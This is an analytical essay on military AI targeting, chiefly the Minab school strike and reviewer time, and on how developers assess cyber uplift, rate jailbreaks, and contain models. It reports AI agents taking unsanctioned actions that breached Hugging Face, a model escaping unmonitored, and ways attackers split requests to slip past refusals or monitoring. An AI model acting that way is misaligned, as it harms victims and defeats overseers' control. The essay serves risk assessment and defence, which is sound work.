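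Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that when developers and governments assess AI risks, they concentrate on whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mostly neglect intelligence, surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces already use AI. They also worry that personal data inside commercial models could help hostile forces find people, and that developers have no reliable way to prevent this. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

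Events since then have strengthened their complaint about priorities. Within two years, a general-purpose commercial model was part of the main US targeting system during a war. They do not show how much a commercial model would add to an adversary's targeting, though, and it might add little for an army that already has specialised software.

### When a force outruns its own checks

The other danger is the force's own speed. AI can propose targets faster than people can check them, so mistakes that a slower staff would have caught can cause harm.

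Suppose four reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a total of 2,400 minutes. If the staff propose 80 targets a day, the reviewers have 30 minutes for each. If AI raises the number to 800 and nobody hires more reviewers, they have three minutes for each. The next table extends the example to the numbers reported from Iran, although the military has not said how many people reviewed targets there.

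| Proposed targets a day | Time for each with four reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 300 | 8 minutes | 15 |
| 500 | 4.8 minutes | 25 |
| 800 | 3 minutes | 40 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes | 50 |
| 5,000 | 29 seconds | 250 |

Mistaken strikes can rise much faster than the number of targets when reviewers have less time for each one. Suppose 2 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, because the building is a clinic or the vehicle belongs to a farmer. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of these errors in a 30-minute review and half in a three-minute review. With 80 targets a day and 30-minute reviews, 1.6 targets are wrong and reviewers miss 0.16, or about one every six days. With 800 targets a day and three-minute reviews, 16 are wrong and reviewers miss eight, 50 times as many as before.

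Hiring 36 more reviewers would restore the half-hour and cut mistakes to 1.6 a day. That is still ten times as many as before, so to keep the daily total from rising, a force has to review each target more carefully as it speeds up.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab and killed 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most public information comes from a Bloomberg report based on unnamed officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and other outlets have summarised that report.

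The school site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. Satellite images showed a playground and walls that now separated the school from the compound. An analyst had noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

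The administration had ordered an overwhelming air assault on Iran, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that in earlier wars staff could spend hours listing proposed targets and checking whether each fitted the operation's aims. Before this attack, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study where civilians are, and nobody from those teams had looked at the Minab site.

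Officials said that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Both statements can be true, because the staff may have relied on the software for a check that neither it nor anyone else performed.

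No report establishes that an AI system chose the school, and the same mistake is possible without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA relied on outdated maps and databases. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI creates a new kind of error, but better evidence for the danger of processing so many targets. The officials described human time as one of the missing checks, and the staff had little of it for each of more than 1,000 targets.

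More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look at something new, such as a recent satellite image. The reviewer might have noticed a playground after three minutes with that image, but would still have found a military compound after half an hour of rereading the database entry.

### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers varied whether participants received advice, whether it came from a human analyst or an AI system, and how confident participants could be in it, then looked at who changed their answers.

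People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among people with the most experience. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected the results.

If this pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make an officer worse at judging Maven's suggestions by moving her from suspicion to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public answering questions about pictures, with no lives at stake. A trained targeting officer knows much more about the subject and has much more to lose, and either difference could change the result.

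Microsoft's phishing trial is a closer comparison in one respect, because it tested professional analysts on their usual work. Analysts who saw the AI agent wrongly clear a malicious email were 2.7 times as likely to miss it as those working without AI. No public experiment seems to have tested whether AI errors mislead officers in the same way when they use a real targeting system under a realistic time limit.

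Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it, GZERO Media reports. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had picked them. It is unclear from one soldier's experience how common this is or whether he accepted bad targets. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. At Maven's tested accuracy, a user who accepted everything it suggested would have done worse than one who ignored the system. Newer versions are probably better.

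### Whether saved time goes into better checking

Supporters say these systems can make military staff more careful as well as faster. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this claim on Maven's design, in which people validate the labels that AI systems produce, but offers no test of whether the judgements are as good.

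There is still a serious argument that faster data collection would give analysts more time to assess each target. Cukor estimated that staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data, which would leave 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour day. If software halved the collection time and the number of targets stayed the same, analysts would have 309 minutes, about 17 times as long. If it cut the collection time per target by 95 per cent, they could handle ten times as many targets and still spend about 1.7 times as long analysing each one.

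AI can also help catch targeting errors. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for reasons to reject it. A source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Software can run this check on all 1,000 targets without fatigue, which no team of four could do. If the tools had existed in February and had access to the 2019 note, they might have saved the school.

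Commanders decide how to use the time that AI saves, and the record so far is discouraging. Before the attack on Iran, they used the time that Maven saved to plan a larger first day, and the Pentagon had reduced the number of people whose job was to protect civilians. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, though some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

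A study of Maven's first years weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. He found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, and according to the headline, harm increased. But either of two other changes could have raised the number of casualties without AI. Trump had reportedly loosened the rules for strikes in parts of the country in March 2017 (The Intercept, 2019), and the number of strikes rose from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019).

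The other main defence is that commanders remain responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people make the final decisions about what to attack and when. A commander cannot legally pass the blame to software, so one who fears a court martial has a strong reason to slow down. He can also refuse a target list that his staff have not checked properly.

Even a commander who is responsible for every target would need almost 17 hours to spend one minute on each of 1,000, so in practice he has to trust the people and machines below him. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The defence that commanders remain responsible works best where they have enough people checking targets for their approval to be meaningful.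 The Pentagon could show that they do by publishing how many people review targets and how often they reject one.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons leave out

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive requires such weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

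Maven falls largely outside that definition because a person selects the target. If an officer approves a building as a target and a Tomahawk flies to its coordinates, the strike doesn't involve an autonomous weapon, whether she studied the building for three seconds or a day. Like California's law on AI models, the directive applies according to whether a human is involved, with little regard for how fast that human has to work.

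A 2021 memo that does apply to decision support sets out principles for responsible AI, including monitoring systems while they are in use. But the memo has less force, as Alissa Czyz, who led the government audit, told reporters, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." Four of the ten officials in her survey said the requirements for their projects did not match those principles.

In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to account for AI's new abilities, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also told the military to adopt AI faster and to ensure that its AI systems respect the chain of command. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on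 what "autonomous weapons" means and that the existing definitions need updating.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine also adds material on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges the moral and legal problems of relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

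If the military makes that move, the directive could cover more of its targeting, depending on how much the AI is allowed to start on its own. Until then, a force can increase its targets tenfold without falling under the directive's special rules for autonomous weapons, as long as a human approves every target.

### What faster decisions do in a crisis

The best argument that decision support could make a crisis safer is that faster planning can give leaders more time to think. Suppose a government has 30 minutes between the first warning of an attack and the moment it must respond. If its staff need 20 minutes to work out what is happening, its leaders have 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the staff's work to 5 minutes, the leaders have 25.

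The gain disappears if the other side speeds up as well. If faster planning lets it attack with only 15 minutes' warning, the leaders again have only ten minutes to decide, and they now depend on an assessment their staff produced in five. Each side also has more reason to fire early if it thinks the other can find and destroy its missiles within minutes. The new US doctrine includes a version of this reasoning, suggesting that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

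The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to the worry about haste. In October 1962 many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but after nearly a week of secret debate Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He said afterwards that if they had had to act within the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently. The crisis shows that leaders can change their minds for the better when they have time, but it is not direct evidence about AI. Kennedy had that week mainly because the Soviets did not know the Americans had found the missiles, rather than because staff work was slow.

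A mistaken strike can also start a crisis. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade led to large anti-American protests in China and a serious diplomatic dispute, although both governments kept it from escalating. A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day near a third country's diplomats, ships or soldiers has more chances to make such a mistake.

There is little direct evidence on AI and escalation. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But those models are now old, and because the experiment left the decisions to them, it cannot show what happens when human leaders make the decisions and AI speeds up their staff.

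*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) lists escalation among four areas that need research before armed forces can use AI agents responsibly in cyber operations. Researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point chose the four areas through three months of expert discussion, so the list shows what experts worry about, not how likely it is to happen.

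A better test would give experienced officials the same crisis with a fast staff and with a slow one, and compare how often they attacked and how often they found out that a warning was false in each case. The war with Iran cannot replace that test, because the order for an overwhelming assault came first and caused the shortage of time to check targets.

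## How to assess a model that does not attack on its own

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI model, Model X, and must decide how to release it. Assessors told it to break into a simulated corporate network without help, and it failed all ten times. In 1,000 other test runs, it did only what its users asked. But when nine experienced intrusion specialists worked with it, an operation that takes them 100 hours without AI took 52.

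The failed attacks and clean runs are weaker evidence against autonomous attacks than they look. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten failures cannot rule out a success rate as high as 26 per cent, and ruling out a rate of 10 per cent would take about 30 failures in a row. At the same level, 1,000 runs without an unsanctioned action are compatible with a true rate of up to three such actions per 1,000 runs.

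The speed-up of 1.92 is uncertain too. If an expert's times on two similar operations typically differ by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to the model, a test of nine people is consistent with a true speed-up of roughly 1.1 to 3.3.

### What company policies count as dangerous

The large AI developers each publish a policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Most of these policies have one threshold for helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and another for completing a whole attack without a human, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include all six companies in the table below.

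Model X falls between the two thresholds because the people it helps are already experts and it cannot finish an attack alone. The Forum acknowledges that the policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms. Both points are doubtful, because the best teams in the NeuroGrid contest seemed to gain the most speed from AI, and Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American networks suggests that norms do not hold states back much.

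The table paraphrases the thresholds as they stood in January 2026 and applies them to Model X.

| Policy | What the model must be able to do | Does Model X reach it? | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling operations, including by automating whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Unclear | Time each step to see whose hours it saves |
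| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Probably not | Unaided exploit development, and more attempts on the simulated network |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Unclear | An estimate of the added harm |
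| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Yes, if 1.92 is "significant" and the operation was destructive | An expert trial on a destructive attack |
| Meta | Compromise a well-protected corporate network automatically, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch, or cause widespread damage through scaled-up fraud | Not shown | Tests on zero-days and fraud |
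| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or let an expert group carry out novel strategies against hardened targets | Not shown | A novice trial, and an expert trial on targets that have resisted attack |
| Amazon | Let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow | Not tested | A trial with moderately skilled people |

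Microsoft's policy is the only one of the six whose threshold explicitly mentions expert attackers. But the threshold covers experts who do something novel, so it does not cover a team that runs its usual operation in 52 hours.

Anthropic's wording fits Model X best because "enhance" covers help for a human, but the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, so that wording may have changed. Like several others, it uses the word "significant", which nobody has defined. The Forum admits that developers have to use their own judgement, so two companies could get identical results from the same trial and reach opposite conclusions.

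### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Whether Model X counts as High depends on how one reads "including". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the version in the table, treats automation as a requirement and objects that AI could make human hackers much more effective before it automates their work. On a looser reading, automation is one way to remove a bottleneck, and making specialists faster could be another.

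Model X would have removed a bottleneck only if the 48 hours it saved were those of specialists the team cannot replace, so even on the looser reading, an assessor would need to know whose hours they were.

A model's rating under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* affects what the company has to do. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

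OpenAI first applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. Before settling the question, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

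That phrase is looser than the framework's "without human intervention". A person who picks the target, approves the plan and leaves the rest to the model has intervened but has not guided each step. If OpenAI now reads the Critical level this way, it could cover a lot of work that skilled operators direct. It still would not cover Model X, which needs an expert for much of the operation.

OpenAI could treat uplift with the same caution it showed in August. An assessor who cannot rule out that Model X removes a bottleneck would then apply the High safeguards before running the expert trial. This would delay some harmless models, but recruiting experts in advance would shorten the delay.

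OpenAI is revising the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and the early results from Astra as the reasons for a broader approach. The announced changes concern isolating models, monitoring them and training them to behave as intended. They mainly respond to unsanctioned action, and none of them is a new test of how much faster an expert works with a model's help.

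A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, deals with legal requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the first, so the same model could need attention under one policy and not the other.

### From a threshold to an estimate of harm

Google DeepMind once had separate thresholds for cyber autonomy and cyber uplift. By January 2026 it had a single uplift threshold based on expected harm. The company has to estimate that harm, but it doesn't have to decide how much of the work a human must do, because a model that speeds up an expert and one that acts alone both count if the expected harm is great enough.

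Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried to do this for nine kinds of cyberattack in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Their basic formula has four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten teams each have 5,200 working hours a year, one operation in ten succeeds, and each success does £100,000 of damage. Without AI, each team runs 52 operations a year, and the expected harm across all ten teams is £5.2 million. With Model X, each team can run 100 operations a year.

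Working faster most obviously lets a team make more attempts, but the team can also use the saved time in other ways. The success rates and losses below are invented.

| What teams do with the saved hours | Operations per team | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have no model | 52 | 10% | £100,000 | £5.2 million |
| Run more operations | 100 | 10% | £100,000 | £10 million |
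| Prepare each operation better | 52 | 15% | £100,000 | £7.8 million |
| Attack richer victims | 52 | 10% | £180,000 | £9.4 million |
| Take time off | 52 | 10% | £100,000 | £5.2 million |

The same speed-up can therefore nearly double the harm or add nothing. Cheaper operations could also attract new teams, which would raise the number of attackers. Because the factors multiply, a 20 per cent increase in each would slightly more than double the total.

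The formula also shows that Google DeepMind's threshold lacks a figure for "severe" and an estimate of how many hostile teams could get access. An assessor would need both, and the expert trial would not supply them. If "severe" meant an extra £50 million a year, ten teams that used Model X to run more operations would add only £4.8 million. It would take about 105 such teams to reach the threshold.

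### What the nine risk models found

Murray and colleagues first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the harm from each kind of attack when the attackers had little or no help from AI. The attackers ranged from amateurs to well-resourced groups. The researchers broke each attack into steps and estimated the chance of success at each one.

They then asked how AI would change the four factors. They used a model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks, as evidence of what it can do. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover all nine kinds, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked those answers for implausible values. The researchers combined the estimates by drawing many random values from each person's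 range, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

With the best AI systems of the time, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine cases, and it rose further in projections for AI that could reliably do every task in the two sets. All four factors contributed to the increase. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, which is a reason to be wary of policies that focus on novices.

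These models account for expert speed mainly through what Murray and colleagues call "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks that people can launch, which is close to throughput uplift. Experts looked at which tasks an AI system could solve and judged how many more attacks people would attempt as a result, but nobody timed any attackers. A ransomware expert may have little idea how to turn a benchmark score into attacks per year.

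The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts per attacker, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Still, the number of attempts depends most on speed and is among the least certain numbers in the calculation. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts often expected smaller increases in the quantities and expressed less uncertainty than the humans, but their narrower ranges are not necessarily more accurate.

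Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Uncertainty builds up quickly across the factors. For example, if the true value of each factor could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, and the errors are independent, total harm could range from about a quarter to four times its estimate. For Model X, an estimate of £10 million would mean a range of about £2.5 million to £40 million.

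The proportional change in harm from a model is easier to estimate than the total harm. If Model X changes only the number of attempts, errors in the other three factors cancel out when an assessor divides the harm with the model by the harm without it. The ratio then depends only on how much faster attackers get and what they do with the time they save. A trial with expert attackers would improve these risk models a lot by replacing the guess about speed with a measurement, but assessors would still have to estimate how attackers use that time.

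### Thresholds that combine several tests

A developer rarely has one decisive result, and Model X's results are mixed. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have proposed basing cyber thresholds on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked uncertain facts. Each link has a probability, so new evidence about one fact changes the estimates for the others. Murray and colleagues use such networks to connect the steps of an attack with its likely damage.

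In the simplest version, the fact in question is whether Model X would help skilled attackers substantially. Before testing, suppose the assessor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. A small expert trial then finds a large speed-up. Such a result would turn up 80 per cent of the time if the model does help substantially and 20 per cent of the time, by luck, if it does not. The new estimate is:

0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.63

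The assessor also has to account for the failed attacks on the simulated network. Suppose 60 per cent of models that help experts substantially would fail that test, compared with 90 per cent of models that do not. Including this result lowers the estimate from 63 to 53 per cent. The drop is small because many models that cannot finish an attack alone are still very useful to someone who can.

The developer would have to add safeguards if the threshold were 50 per cent, but not if it were 60 per cent. It would therefore still need to use judgement, and all of these probabilities are invented. But using the probability network would force the developer to write down its assumptions where others could challenge them, and would show which further test is worth paying for. Another failed run on the same test network would barely change the estimate, while a larger expert trial could change it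 a lot.

### Whether a jailbreak would speed up experts

If the developer gives Model X safeguards against offensive use, the question becomes how much an attacker gains by getting past them. After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, on which it was working with its Project Glasswing partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four points and add the scores to get a level from 0 to 4:

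- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The top score for capability gain requires a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or "significantly accelerates domain experts", and misuse that would have severe consequences. This is one of the few published criteria that treat speeding up experts as a danger without requiring the model to act alone. A jailbreak that restored all of Model X's help could get the top score even though the model has never completed an attack.

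A jailbreak's score would depend on what attackers already have. Suppose the best available models already cut an operation to 60 hours, and the jailbroken model cuts it to 52. The jailbreak then gives a speed-up of only 1.15, and its score should be much lower. Assessors would therefore also need to time the operation with those available models. Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before it became public would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

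Anthropic lowers the capability-gain score if an expert has to sort a jailbreak's useful outputs from its false ones. This makes sense for novices, who cannot do the sorting, but skilled operators can do it and lose only time. For them, assessors should measure how long the sorting takes before reducing the score by much.

Discoverability has a similar weakness. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find can score zero, although a state intelligence agency can spend months looking for it. The jailbreaks that score lowest on this measure may therefore be the ones that only the most capable attackers have. Adding the four scores limits this problem, because a high capability gain still raises the total. Assessors can also raise the final level if they think it underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

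The scale also rates jailbreaks rather than models. If a developer released Model X with no cyber safeguards, hostile experts would not need a jailbreak, so the scale would not apply.

### Safeguards against a hostile operator

If the assessor decides that Model X needs safeguards because it speeds up experts, the main difficulty is that a criminal and an authorised red team can ask for the same thing. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups for Fable 5. It blocks plainly harmful work such as ransomware and allows ordinary defensive work such as fixing known flaws. The two groups in between are dual-use. Anthropic intends to block the riskier one, which includes penetration testing and exploit development, until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

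*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by their content. A developer would weigh how much an answer contributes to an attack, and how dangerous that attack is, against how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. The developer would also consider the request's technical complexity. This works even when the developer does not know who is asking, but it works less well against a specialist who splits an operation into small requests that would each be fine from someone else.

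Monitoring a whole account over time can catch some hostile operators, but it can also flag many more legitimate users because there are far more of them. Suppose an operation takes 200 requests, and monitoring flags 2 per cent of a hostile operator's requests and 0.1 per cent of a legitimate professional's. It would flag about 98 per cent of hostile operations at least once, but also about 18 per cent of legitimate ones. If 100 hostile operators and 100,000 professionals each carry out one operation, only about one flagged user in 185 is hostile.

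Verified access makes it much easier to find hostile operators among flagged users. If 95 per cent of the professionals prove who they are and move to a separate programme, and no hostile operator gets into it, about one in ten of the remaining flagged users is hostile. A small team could investigate them. The assumption that no hostile operator gets into the programme is weak, because attackers steal accounts and buy illegally resold access.

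Companies already use this approach for their strongest models. OpenAI first offered Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even after OpenAI released the model more widely, it kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI conceded that these limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

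A model such as Model X, which does not attack on its own, may be harder to monitor than one that does. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* says that careful prompting might trick safeguards into allowing one answer, but that a 32-step attack using huge amounts of text is much harder to hide. An expert who needs help with only a few difficult steps gives the developer much less to notice, so monitoring built to catch autonomous attacks could miss the people who benefit most from Model X.

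A developer can give defenders the model early without having to identify attackers. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. The newsletter post proposes releasing a model in stages: to selected partners while they fix important software, then to all security teams, and finally to everyone. For Model X, the developer could time each stage by how many organisations have installed the fixes. A fixed schedule would be simpler, but a stage might end before some important systems were patched.

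### Safeguards against unsanctioned action

Checking who the user was would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the user was OpenAI, which was entitled to run its own models. The safeguard for that kind of failure is containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach if it does something nobody asked for.

After the attack, OpenAI required stronger isolation for work that runs code written by its models. It redesigned its networks so that breaking into one part should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. It also started running detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every small piece of text it produces. If these and further checks point to a serious breach, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing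 power as the work it covers.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This is a problem for any plan that uses a model's test results to decide how much containment it needs.

Model X took no unsanctioned actions in 1,000 test runs, which is encouraging. But if the true rate were three in 1,000, a million runs by customers would produce 3,000 such actions. Most might be trivial, especially since the model struggles to complete a long attack. The developer should still limit what the model can reach during testing, particularly in a trial with expert attackers, which would require turning off the safeguards that normally block their requests.

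Containment does little to stop a hostile expert. A sandbox in the developer's laboratory has no effect on a customer who copies code from the model into his own tools. Even a perfect sandbox on the customer's side would not help, because he controls it and can open it.

The two sets of safeguards overlap. OpenAI said later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The company had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Training a model to refuse harmful actions can stop it from carrying out a criminal's request or a harmful plan of its own. Better-patched software also makes both kinds of attack harder. But a developer with only one set of safeguards should not assume that it has dealt with the other risk.

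OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes a similar division. It prioritises containment during research, close monitoring of the model's behaviour during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misbehaviour during external use. Model X would need some of each, but most of the effort should go into the last stage, when hostile experts could get access to it.

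### Government testing before release

A developer has an interest in finding that its model is safe and usually has no access to the best attackers. Governments can help with both problems. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI innovation and security set out a closer role for the government and provided for a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

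Anthropic said it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the order's approach. It promised to give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. The agencies could run their own tests before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic also promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for their research. These are one company's commitments. The common industry standard it wants is voluntary, though it also called for binding rules that apply equally to all developers.

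The order did not prevent the confusion over Fable 5, which the government restricted ten days later. Early access helps only if officials agree beforehand on what they are testing and what result would justify delaying a release. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The strength of a safeguard does not measure how much an expert would gain by getting past it.

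Government testers could lend Model X's developer skilled people, such as the NSA's red teams, for a timed comparison between Model X and the best existing model. The developer could then use the measured speed-up in its risk estimate. This could add much more than repeating the attacks on the simulated network, which would mostly confirm what the developer already knows.

Such a trial would take each expert nearly four weeks. At 40 hours a week, a 100-hour operation with the older tools takes two and a half weeks, and the same kind of operation with Model X takes another 1.3 weeks. Testers could shorten the wait by timing everyone on the older tools before the new model arrives, but then they could not tell how much of the improvement came from practice. It would be better for half of the experts to complete their first operation in advance and the other half to start with Model X. The second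 group would still need the full four weeks after the model arrives, so if a developer gives the government only a few days before release, the government will again test only whether the model can attack alone.
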